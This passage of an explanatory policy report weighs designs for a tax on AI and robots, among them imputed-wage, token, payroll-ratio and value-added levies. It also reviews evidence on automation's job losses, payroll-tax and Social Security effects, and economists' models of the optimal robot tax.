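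Irwin and colleagues list further ways to cheat. A company could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports, or understate the tokens its model uses for reasoning that customers never see. They propose that the cloud company running the model should first check the token count from outside. If that fails, the cloud company would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that model. As a last resort, the AI company would have to give auditors access to the model's inner workings. They rate the token tax as highly auditable in their comparison of robot taxes, yet they acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so only the third and most intrusive method would work for now.

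A percentage tax wouldn't need most of that administrative system. Tax officials could compare the AI company's invoices with the deductions its customers claim, which is ordinary tax work. This would be difficult if one company owned both the model and the call center, because it would have no reason to invoice itself.

Irwin and colleagues also propose an exemption that would defeat Gates's purpose. To avoid discouraging investment, they would tax AI services only when final consumers buy them, not when businesses buy them as an input. A call center that serves other businesses could replace every agent with AI and owe none of this tax.

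The same paper considers taxing computation, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a model performs. This may be easier to audit, but if engineers halved the operations a model needs per token, the tax on 1,000 tokens of output would also halve. A tax on tokens would fall only if the model needed fewer tokens to finish the job.

### A charge on companies with small payrolls

The government could look for companies that sell a lot while paying few people, whatever technology they use. Abbott and Bogenschneider's *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018) lists a "corporate self-employment tax" as a possible reform. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers* (2017) explains that this tax would replace the wage taxes a company would have paid for human workers, and could depend on the ratio of its profits to what it pays its employees.

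With 100 agents, the call center earned about 17 cents of profit for each dollar of wages. With AI it has no wages at all, so the ratio has no value, and a workable formula has to avoid dividing by payroll. One option is to compare each company's payroll with a norm for its industry:

tax = 15.3% × (sales × normal share of sales paid in wages − actual wages)

The call center used to spend two-thirds of its sales revenue on wages. If that were the industry norm, the call center would owe $612,000 in year one and $306,000 in year five, when its sales are $3 million. The new rival would owe the same amount, and neither company could cut its bill by hiding its AI use.

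Tax returns already contain the data, but setting the norm is difficult. If officials update it as the industry automates, both the norm and the tax fall toward zero. If they freeze it, the tax in 2040 would depend on how call centers worked in 2026. Some businesses, such as wholesalers of expensive goods, also have small payrolls for reasons unrelated to automation.

Companies could also manipulate the ratio. The call center could merge with a cleaning company whose payroll is above its own norm, and the extra wages would cancel part of the shortfall. A company that contracts out its cleaning and security would look more automated than one that employs its own staff. Oberson describes a related version that uses the ratio of sales to the number of employees. It would reward a company for splitting one full-time job into two part-time ones. Using profit as the base would add the risk that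 multinationals move their profits abroad.

### A levy on value added in place of wages

In the late 1970s, politicians and economists in Germany and Austria began debating a broader base for employers' social security contributions. Employers there pay the contributions on wages, as in the United States, and reformers proposed charging them on value added instead. Opponents called this a machine tax. Value added is a company's sales minus its purchases from other companies. It equals the sum of wages, profits, interest and the wear on equipment, so a machine's earnings are still taxed when they replace a worker's.

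tax = rate × (sales − purchases from other companies)

The base is much broader than wages, so the rate can be lower. Acemoglu and colleagues put labor's share of national income at 56%, and multiplying that by FICA's 15.3% rate gives about 8.6%. The United States could replace FICA with a somewhat lower rate than that, because some labor income, such as pay above the taxable maximum, is exempt from part of the tax today.

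With 100 agents, the call center's value added was $5 million, and the levy would have been $430,000, well below the $612,000 in FICA taxes that the agents' jobs generated. After automation, the company buys $1 million of tokens, so its value added falls to $4 million and its levy to $344,000. The AI company owes the levy on its own value added, which could bring in up to $86,000 more. If all of that value arises in the United States, the total is still $430,000, so automation doesn't reduce the revenue from the levy.

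By year five the call center would owe $163,400. The levy falls because competition has halved the company's sales, leaving that money with its customers. To keep its revenue, a government would have to collect it from whatever those customers buy next. If tokens became cheaper and the company kept the savings, its levy would rise because it would be spending less on purchases from others.

The calculation doesn't let the company deduct the $1 million AI system. A full deduction for equipment would make the levy similar to an ordinary value-added tax, which taxes consumption and largely exempts investment. Without the deduction, the levy would make every machine more expensive, including wind turbines and hospital scanners.

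Companies can reduce value added on paper by paying inflated license fees to a foreign affiliate, much as they already reduce taxable profit. Value added is also hard to measure for banks and insurers, because much of what they earn is built into interest rates and premiums. But tax officials wouldn't have to define a robot, trace layoffs to automation or count AI tokens.

| Design | Year one | Year five | New rival in year five | Effect of cheaper tokens |
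|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed wage for each worker replaced | $612,000 | $689,000 | $0 | None |
| Imputed wage for each call | $612,000 | $689,000 | $689,000 | None |
| 15.3% of the system's price | $153,000 | $0 | $153,000 | None |
| 15.3% of token spending | $153,000 | $15,300 | $15,300 | Tax falls with the price |
| $1.53 per million tokens | $153,000 | $153,000 | $153,000 | Tax overtakes the price |
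| Charge on small payrolls | $612,000 | $306,000 | $306,000 | Only through lower sales |
| 8.6% levy on value added | $344,000 | $163,400 | $163,400 | Tax rises if the company keeps the savings |

All of these figures assume that the companies don't change their behavior to avoid the tax.

### Software that helps workers, and work nobody did before

Few jobs can be automated as completely as the 100 in the example. Daubanes and Yanni point out that most jobs combine tasks that are easy to automate with others that need judgment or social skills, so a fair tax would require estimating how much each machine replaces people and how much it helps them.

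Suppose the AI only drafts answers, and 60 agents can now do the work of 100. If the company lays off 40 people, the government loses $244,800 in FICA, which a tax on an imputed wage could recover. If the company instead keeps all 100 and wins enough business to handle 1.67 million calls, its FICA is unchanged, but it has avoided hiring about 67 more agents. A tax on replaced workers would not count those 67 jobs, while a token tax would charge the company the same amount per call with or without layoffs.

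A tax of 61 cents a call could account for human help by letting the company subtract the FICA it pays on its agents. The company would then owe about $408,000 on 1.67 million calls. But it would owe the same amount if it had raised output by training its agents better, without any AI.

Some machine work has no human job to compare it with. The call center might use AI to check every recording for mistakes, which would never have been worth paying a person to do. The government has lost no FICA on that work, and a charge equal to a human reviewer's FICA could stop it. A percentage tax on tokens does less harm because the tax on a cheap task is small.

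### Models run in-house and work bought from abroad

A company can avoid a token bill by downloading a free model and running it on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues consider this a central weakness of their proposal, and suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how companies use them. That would be a lot of surveillance for a payroll tax, and tax authorities would still have to separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a search engine whose results may later be used to train AI, where it is unclear whether the electricity used to produce those results counts as AI use. The imputed wage, the charge on small payrolls and the levy on value added don't depend on where the model runs.

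Foreign work is a problem for every design, partly because FICA barely covers it. FICA generally applies to work done in the United States, whatever the worker's nationality, but it applies to work done abroad mainly when a US citizen or resident does it for an American employer. If the call center hired 100 agents in Manila instead of buying AI, it would normally owe no FICA on them. A tax on machines alone would therefore give foreign workers a tax advantage over both American workers and AI.

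Irwin and colleagues would charge the token tax where the customer is billed, so an American company couldn't escape it by using a data center overseas. But the company could still avoid the tax by hiring a foreign call center that buys the tokens itself, because the bill for tokens would then go to a company outside the United States. To close that gap, Congress would have to tax imported services. European countries do this with their value-added taxes, but FICA has no equivalent.

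### Beneficial uses

If Congress wanted to avoid taxing beneficial uses of AI, as Gates asked in August, it could exempt certain buyers, such as hospitals and schools, far more easily than certain uses. The tax authority already knows which organizations are hospitals, but not whether a hospital's AI is reading scans or collecting unpaid bills.

An exemption for buyers would leave out much of the work Gates has in mind, because hospitals hire outside companies. If half of the call center's calls were to book medical appointments, the center could report those calls separately and pay the 61-cent charge only on the other 500,000. A token tax would require metering each client separately, which is feasible for a large contract. The charge on small payrolls and the levy on value added apply to the whole company, so they would need rules for dividing its sales and costs between exempt and taxable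 work. Each rule would give companies a reason to relabel ordinary business as medical or educational.

### Which design is closest to a unit of labor?

Taxing an imputed wage for each task comes closest to the unit of labor Gates described to Klein. It charges the 61 cents of FICA that an agent's call would have generated, treats old and new companies alike, and doesn't shrink when tokens get cheaper. The token tax Gates proposed in August is much easier to bill but matches that unit least closely. If charged as a percentage of spending, it would replace only about 2% of the lost FICA by year five.

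A tax on each task requires tasks that officials can count. Driving is probably the best case. A trucker who earns $60,000 and drives 100,000 miles a year generates $9,180 in FICA taxes, or about 9 cents a mile, and a driverless truck's odometer would record the miles to be taxed. Calls are harder, because one may settle a complicated insurance claim and another may last ten seconds, and a company could count several conversations as one. Legal research and software engineering have no natural unit, since a lawyer's memo, for example, can take an hour or a month.

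Even with a good unit of work, the tax rate would go out of date. The figure of 61 cents per call is based on an agent handling 10,000 calls a year. If better software let human agents handle 20,000 for the same pay, the FICA on a human call would fall to about 31 cents, and equal treatment would require halving the tax on the machine. Officials would have to revise the rate for every taxed occupation as technology changed, and companies would lobby over each revision.

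The levy on value added is the most practical way to treat people and machines alike across the whole economy. But it abandons FICA's base, so it can't charge a robot what a person would owe in FICA, and it also lowers the tax on human work. If Congress wanted to keep to Gates's wording, it could start by taxing driverless miles and customer calls handled by machines. That would leave out software engineering and paralegal work, two of the jobs he expects AI to affect first.

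## How many jobs has automation removed, and how much payroll tax has gone with them?

Automation has so far removed too few American jobs to reduce payroll tax revenue much. The best-known study of industrial robots estimates that they had eliminated a net total of about 400,000 US jobs by 2007, and companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. If all of those jobs had paid $50,000 a year and nobody had found other work, the government would be losing about $4.7 billion a year, or less than 0.3% of FICA revenue. Gates's fiscal argument therefore depends mostly on future job losses to AI.

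### Jobs lost to industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied machines that weld, paint, assemble and pack without a human operator. It compared 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. A zone counted as highly exposed if its workers were concentrated in industries where robots were spreading quickly.

American industries could have adopted robots in response to local troubles that also eliminated jobs, so "Robots and Jobs" measures the spread of robots using their adoption by the same industries in five European countries. The paper also controls for imports from China and the decline of routine work, and checks that the commuting zones most exposed to robots weren't already on a different path between 1970 and 1990.

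One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots, or about six jobs lost per robot. Roughly two-thirds of the fall in demand for labor came from businesses such as shops, builders and personal services, because local people had less to spend. A tax based on the workers a robot directly replaced would not count those jobs.

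The national loss is smaller because robots make goods cheaper for people elsewhere and raise profits that households across the country share. Using a model that accounts for both effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and a 0.42% fall in wages. The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, which gives the total of 400,000 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figure than the local ones because it depends on the model. When they extended the local comparison to 2014, the effect on employment was 40% smaller and the effect on wages was 40% larger.

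European evidence is less bleak. Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries, most of them European. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's summary, they found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skill workers. Comparing industries can miss the damage to nearby shops and builders, which may explain part of the difference. But Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, compared local areas in Germany and still found no effect on total employment. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but growth in business services offset the loss. Existing factory workers mostly kept their jobs, while young people found fewer openings.

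### AI and young workers

Something similar may be happening with AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed group of firms. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, then follows employment by age in each group from January 2021 to June 2026.

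They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. For people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

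The gap came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to assist with tasks. The result held when technology firms and computer occupations were excluded, so a slump in the tech industry can't fully explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, employment trends in some of the occupations already differed before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms. The gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, which makes AI a more plausible cause than it was in 2025 but doesn't prove it.

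Other research has found very little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations it covered, all of them exposed to AI, including software development and customer support. The study ended in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves, so it is good evidence that the first chatbots didn't displace many workers but weak evidence about the effects of 2026 models.

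The Tax Foundation also sees little evidence that AI is the main cause of weak entry-level hiring. It cites a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found workforce changes similar to those that followed personal computers and other earlier technologies.

Nationally, weak hiring is more evident than mass layoffs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, describes the market as "low-hire, low-fire". Low unemployment is compatible with the findings on young workers because they make up a small part of the workforce and may stay in education or take other jobs.

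### Why the 208,000 figure can mislead

The count of 208,000 comes from economists at Goldman Sachs. It includes only job cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

The count is too low if companies reduce their staff without layoffs, by freezing hiring, not posting a job or leaving positions empty when people quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers opened up through reduced hiring. Goldman used its own model, which doesn't rely on announcements, to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

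The count of layoffs attributed to AI is too high if companies blame AI for other problems. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming the layoffs strictly on automation, because evidence of productivity gains at work is still scarce.

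A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that can't yet do their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. The distinction makes little difference to payroll tax revenue, since the wages are gone either way, but it matters for Gates's proposed tax because there may be no machine labor to tax.

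The reasons employers give for job cuts seem to shift from month to month. Challenger's firm counted 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October, even though AI models had not become less capable. A few large companies can dominate a single month's count, and by the fall, employers were citing market and economic conditions more often than AI for the year's cuts.

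### What the lost jobs cost in payroll tax

The Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) reports about $1,726 billion in payroll tax receipts for 2025, with $1,323 billion for Social Security and $403 billion for Medicare. The total is about a third of federal revenue.

If the 208,000 people had each earned $50,000 and none had found new work, the yearly loss would be:

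208,000 × $50,000 × 15.3% = $1.59 billion

The government collects that much payroll tax in about eight hours. Many of the people who lost jobs in technology earned more, but even at $100,000 each, the lost payroll tax would be $3.2 billion.

| Estimate | Jobs | FICA taxes a year at $50,000 each | Share of 2025 receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies blamed on AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | $1.6 billion | 0.09% |
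| Goldman's drag of 11,000 a month, if it had lasted all 42 months | 462,000 | $3.5 billion | 0.20% |
| Industrial robots, 1993 to 2007 | 400,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.18% |

The first row assumes that nobody found another job, which is surely wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find work, with people aged 35 and over affected most. Five extra weeks without pay for all 208,000 workers would mean a one-time loss of about $153 million in FICA taxes. Lower pay in their next jobs would add to that loss every year.

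AI investment has also created taxable wages. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. If each job paid $50,000 a year, together they would generate $2.4 billion a year in payroll tax, more than was lost to the layoffs. But some of these workers would have had other jobs anyway, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

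Lower wages can cost the Treasury more than lost jobs do. If the 0.42% fall in wages that Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed to robots applied to all the wages taxed in 2025, receipts would fall by about $7.2 billion, over twice the FICA on 400,000 jobs. Employers wouldn't announce that loss, and Gates's tax would recover the money only if it covered the robots' work and not just recent layoffs. In the ADP data, AI has so far affected employment but not base pay.

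### How much of the trust funds' shortfall comes from aging and wages

Social Security and Medicare are running short of money whatever happens with AI. Their trust funds hold reserves from years when taxes exceeded costs, and once the reserves are gone, the programs can pay out only as much as they take in.

| Trust fund | Reserves run out | Benefits payable at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security retirement and survivors | Fourth quarter of 2032 | 78% |
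| Medicare hospital insurance | Second quarter of 2033 | 89% |
| Social Security disability | Not before 2100 | 100% |
| Both Social Security funds, if combined | Third quarter of 2034 | 83% |

The dates are the Trustees' best estimates. *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, independently projects that the combined funds will last slightly longer and that Social Security's income will cover 86% of benefits when they run out.

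The Trustees put Social Security's 75-year shortfall at 4.42% of taxable payroll, or about $470 billion a year at 2025 wage levels. Recovering Social Security's share of the FICA taxes on all 208,000 jobs would close about 0.3% of that gap.

Aging accounts for most of Social Security's shortfall. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) reports that there are now about 2.6 workers per beneficiary, and that the ratio will fall to 2.3 by 2034 and 1.9 by 2075. If average benefits stayed the same share of average wages, that decline alone would raise the program's cost from 15.37% of taxable payroll in 2026 to about 21%. The Trustees project a peak of 20.45%, so the decline can explain the entire increase.

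The distribution of wages affects payroll tax revenue because Social Security taxes each worker's earnings only up to a maximum. When Congress last overhauled the program, in 1983, the tax covered 90% of earnings. Pay then rose much faster at the top than in the middle, so a larger share of earnings exceeded the maximum. The Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v. 2032* estimates that only 82.5% of earnings are now taxable, which costs the program $112 billion a year. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* cites calculations by Social Security's actuaries that a gradual return to 90% would close 22% of the 75-year shortfall if the newly taxed earnings counted toward benefits, and 28% if they did not.

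Uneven wage growth therefore probably accounts for about a quarter of the shortfall, and aging for most of the rest. The split is rough because those percentages measure what a future reform would recover. They leave out the revenue the program has already lost, the decline in wages as a share of national income, and the growth of health benefits, which are exempt from payroll tax. The Roosevelt Institute attributes two-thirds of the shortfall that developed between 1983 and 2024 to the passage of time, since each new 75-year projection drops an early year and adds a distant one in which costs exceed revenue. Costs in those distant years are high mainly because of aging.

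Automation is one of several explanations for uneven wage growth, so it accounts for less than a quarter of the shortfall so far. These estimates don't show how much less.

### If 10% of taxable wages disappeared

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, doesn't expect AI to shrink payroll tax revenue. It expects payroll tax receipts to remain stable relative to the size of the economy through 2036, and it assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade.

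Other forecasters expect far more disruption. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs predicts that AI will displace about 9% of the workforce, or about 15 million people, over a decade, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). If they all earned $50,000 a year and never worked again, the yearly loss in FICA taxes would be $115 billion. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions, so the loss might arrive in bursts. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, simulated the displacement of 10% of the workforce and concluded that federal revenue is highly vulnerable.

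If 10% of taxable wages disappeared and nothing else changed, annual FICA receipts would fall by about $173 billion from their 2025 level. Social Security would lose $132 billion of that and Medicare $40 billion. Social Security's costs already exceeded its income by $160 billion in 2025, and the gap would grow to about $292 billion.

The combined Social Security reserves were $2,561 billion at the end of 2025. If the full loss began in 2027, the reserves would run out around 2032 instead of 2034, and incoming revenue would then cover about three-quarters of benefits. These rough figures ignore any rise in early retirement or disability claims.

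The number of jobs represented by a 10% loss of wages depends on what those jobs pay. Social Security's receipts imply taxed wages of about $10.7 trillion, so a 10% loss equals about 21 million jobs at $50,000. If AI replaced well-paid lawyers and engineers first, fewer job losses would remove the same amount of pay, and part of that pay would be above the taxable maximum. FICA revenue would then fall less, but income tax revenue would fall more. Price and Suresh stress this danger because individual income and payroll taxes together supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024.

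### What could offset the loss

The most important offset is new work. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market permanently, so the tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell dramatically for many years. Gates expects something closer to that decline, predicting in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that without intervention there will be "far fewer" new jobs than the number of people employed today.

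The disagreement amounts to about $140 billion a year. Suppose AI displaces 1% of workers each year for ten years, and each of them spends six months without a job and then earns 15% less, a pay cut that Acemoglu and colleagues assumed in their tax model. Receipts would be about 2% lower by the tenth year.

| What happens to the displaced 10% | Yearly loss of FICA at 2025 levels |
|---|---|
| Nobody works again, and other wages stay the same | $173 billion |
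| Half find work at their old pay | $86 billion |
| All find work after six months, at 15% less pay | about $33 billion in year ten |

Price and Suresh conclude that simultaneous layoffs from automation would cause a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession, even if the displaced workers looked for new jobs and found similar pay.

Higher wages for everyone else could also make up the loss. If 10% of taxable wages disappeared, the remaining wages would have to rise by 11% to restore the tax base, or about 1.1% a year over a decade on top of normal growth. Unlike the raises after 1983, these would have to go mostly to people earning less than the taxable maximum.

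Corporate tax on higher profits would replace some of the lost revenue. In the 10% scenario, the lost wages would have cost employers about $1.15 trillion, including their share of FICA. If AI did the same work at half the cost and companies kept the savings, profits would rise by about $575 billion. Corporate tax at 21% would then rise by about $120 billion, or 70% of the lost FICA. But workers earning $50,000 would also have paid about $80 billion in income tax, so the corporate tax would replace less than half of the lost FICA and income tax combined.

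How much of the lost wages companies keep as profit depends on the price of AI. Price and Suresh find that if a few firms control AI, most of the lost wages become profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap and anyone can use it, competition leaves little extra profit to tax.

Faster growth might still improve the federal budget as a whole. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, in 2030. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), that scenario already includes a fall in labor's share of income. The gain would be about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects in 2030.

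Over a longer period, higher tax revenue may contribute little to such an improvement. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) looked 30 years ahead in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the mildest of their four scenarios, nobody loses a job, and faster growth leaves federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP below the 175% that CBO projects. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. They doubt that Congress would let spending lag in this way, since it has usually kept much of federal spending in line with GDP. Helping displaced workers would further reduce the gain. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale Budget Lab finding that AI could completely reverse the rise in the national debt only if the government gave these workers no support.

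If wages fell while profits rose sharply, the federal government could collect more tax overall and still have to cut Social Security retirement benefits. The program can't borrow, and corporate tax and most income tax go to the general budget. Congress could prevent the cuts by moving some of the new revenue into the trust funds.

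## Do economists think robots should be taxed?

Most economists who have modeled a robot tax favor a small one or none at all. In the best-known models, the optimal rate ranges from under 1% to about 7% of a robot's cost and usually falls toward zero over time. A full FICA charge would be 15.3% or more. The debate starts from an older theorem that governments should not tax machines if certain conditions hold, and much of the disagreement is about which of those conditions fail in practice.

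### The case for leaving machines untaxed

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved what is now called the production efficiency theorem. An economy has production efficiency when it cannot make more of one thing without making less of another. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should preserve this efficiency even if it needs a lot of revenue and wants to help the poor. It should tax what households buy and earn, but not what businesses buy from each other, including machines.

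Suppose a loaf of bread costs $2 to make with a dough mixer and $2.50 to make by hand. If the government taxed mixers at 60 cents a loaf, bakers would go back to kneading by hand, bread would sell for $2.50, and the tax would raise nothing. If it taxed bread at 50 cents a loaf instead, customers would pay the same $2.50, but bakers would keep their mixers and the government would collect 50 cents a loaf, some of which it could give to the people who used to knead.

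The theorem requires four conditions:

- The government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every type of work, so a typist and a plumber with the same income could face different rates.
- It can distinguish what a household buys from what a business buys.
- Businesses earn no more than the normal return on their investment, or the government taxes away whatever they earn above it.
- Markets work well. Competition sets prices and wages, people can borrow against their future income, and nobody imposes costs on others that prices leave out.

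Under these conditions, equal taxes on people and machines affect production differently. Households supply labor, while businesses buy machines from other businesses. A payroll tax may lead people to work fewer hours, but businesses still have a reason to use those hours as productively as possible. A tax on machines would distort how businesses use them. Under the theorem, the government can still tax the income that households receive from owning machines. In the 1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd argued that this tax should also fall to zero in the long run, but Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning later showed that their result often does not hold.

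Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, argued against a robot tax in a newspaper column soon after Gates's 2017 interview, calling it "protectionism against progress". He argued that society should let machines make it richer, then share the gains through taxes and transfers. He also asked why Gates had singled out robots, when boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking save labor too. Robert Seamans of New York University's business school objected that robots can complement workers as well as replace them. Where robots help workers, a robot tax would also reduce demand for those workers.

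### Taxing robots to narrow wage gaps

The first condition clearly fails in the United States, where two people with the same wage generally owe the same income tax and FICA whatever their occupation. In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) studied what this means for robots, using a model with routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. In their model, routine wages fall and non-routine wages rise as robots get cheaper.

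The government in the model wants to help routine workers, but it can see only people's total earnings, not their hourly wages or hours. Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $30. A routine worker makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours, and a non-routine worker can make the same in about 1,333. If the government is too generous to people who earn $40,000, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify.

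A robot tax would give non-routine workers less reason to cut their hours. If it moved the routine wage to $21 an hour and the non-routine wage to $28.50, the routine worker would earn $42,000 and the non-routine worker would need to work 1,474 hours to match it. The government could then give routine workers more help before non-routine workers started working less.

In the simplest version of the model, companies automate until a robot costs as much as a routine worker:

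routine wage = cost of a robot × (1 + tax rate)

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a 5% robot tax raises routine wages by 5%. With the values they chose to fit US data, it also lowers non-routine wages by about 5%, because companies use fewer of the robots that make those workers more productive.

The first few percentage points of tax do little damage because they discourage only robots that were barely worth buying. The damage then grows much faster than the rate. If hours stay the same, the paper's formula implies that a 5% tax reduces non-routine workers' contribution to output by about 0.26%. A 15.3% tax reduces it by about 2%, nearly eight times as much.

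The full model follows several generations who choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. Guerreiro and colleagues fitted it to US wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017. In the 2020 version of the paper, the best tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps people who chose routine work before robots became cheap. Young people can still choose other work, and the government doesn't want to make routine work too attractive to them.

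The first of those decades began in 1988, so a government that followed the plan would have stopped taxing robots by 2018. But a later version of the model starts in 2018 and again produces three decades of taxes, at 5.15%, 2.18% and 0.62%. At each new starting date there are older routine workers who can't change occupation, so the government has a reason to break its promise to end the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which suggests that Congress could find a temporary robot tax hard to repeal.

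In the later version, the robot tax is worth only 0.21% of consumption to society as a whole. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, while older non-routine workers lose about as much. If robot prices fell as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best tax would start at 5.7% and drop to 0.2% in the second decade. AI prices have also been falling quickly, so this scenario may be more relevant to Gates's proposal.

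The case for a tax also depends on which workers robots replace. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2023) considered three groups: cognitive workers such as managers, routine workers in the middle of the pay scale, and manual workers such as cleaners, whose jobs are hard to automate. A tax that protects routine workers narrows the pay gap between them and cognitive workers but widens the gap between them and manual workers. Thuemmel found that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive, and a tax becomes best as they get cheaper. In an earlier version of his model, the best US tax was 1.8% if workers couldn't change occupation and 0.86% if they could.

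Thuemmel also found that changing the income tax achieves most of the possible gains, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. These findings support Summers's objection to singling out robots, but they don't rule out a tax on equipment in general.

Seamans's objection carries less weight in these models. Robots mostly complement workers who are better paid than those they replace, which is partly why robots widen the wage gap. His objection would be a strong argument against a tax if robots mainly made low-paid workers more productive.

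### A tax rate based on measured wages

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), Costinot and Werning calculated the best robot tax from the effect of robots on wages at different points in the pay distribution, without specifying which tasks robots do. When robots widen pay gaps, the government has to adjust the income tax to keep everyone as well off as before. People then work less, and the income tax raises less revenue. The best robot tax equals that lost revenue per dollar spent on robots, much as a pollution tax would equal the damage per ton.

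If everyone faced the same tax rate and responded in the same way, their formula would reduce to:

robot tax = income tax rate on extra earnings × response of work × (total earnings ÷ spending on robots) × widening of pay gaps

The last term is the percentage by which pay gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the income tax rate is 30%, the response of work is one-third and total earnings are 100 times spending on robots. If 1% more robots widens pay gaps by 0.004%, the best robot tax is 4%. If spending on robots grew tenfold and the other terms stayed the same, the best tax would fall to 0.4%.

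Costinot and Werning show in a simple model that the best tax on robots can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. Each additional robot then has a smaller effect on pay gaps, so discouraging robots does less to narrow them.

For the wage effects, they used Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on US industrial robots. In an April 2022 draft, they put the best tax at 3.78% to 6.42%. Dizikes (2022) reports a lower range from the published paper in *Should we tax robots?*, 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

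This approach doesn't always support a tax on AI. If a technology lowers all wages by the same percentage, the best tax is zero, however large the fall. If it mainly lowers high wages, it narrows pay gaps, and the best policy under the formula is a subsidy. Gates expects AI to affect software engineers early, and they earn well above average. The argument for a tax is much stronger for AI that replaces customer support workers.

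The formula also assumes that the government is willing to adjust the income tax. If it isn't, the optimal tax or subsidy on machines could be much larger. But Costinot and Werning found that the benefits of such a tax are still minimal, and adjusting the income tax may help far more.

### Slowing automation while workers adjust

Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) provides the strongest support for Gates's wish to slow automation. It focuses on a failure of the fourth condition. Displaced workers take time to find new work, and many can't borrow enough to maintain their spending in the meantime. Companies ignore this when they decide how fast to automate.

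Suppose automating a job costs the displaced worker $10,000 in pay this year and produces gains worth $12,500 five years later. At an interest rate of 4%, those gains are worth about $10,300 today, so automation looks worthwhile. But a worker who has run out of savings needs the money now. If she discounts future income at 15% a year, the $12,500 is worth only about $6,200 to her. Even if she received all the later gains, she would be better off with slower automation that gave her time to find another job.

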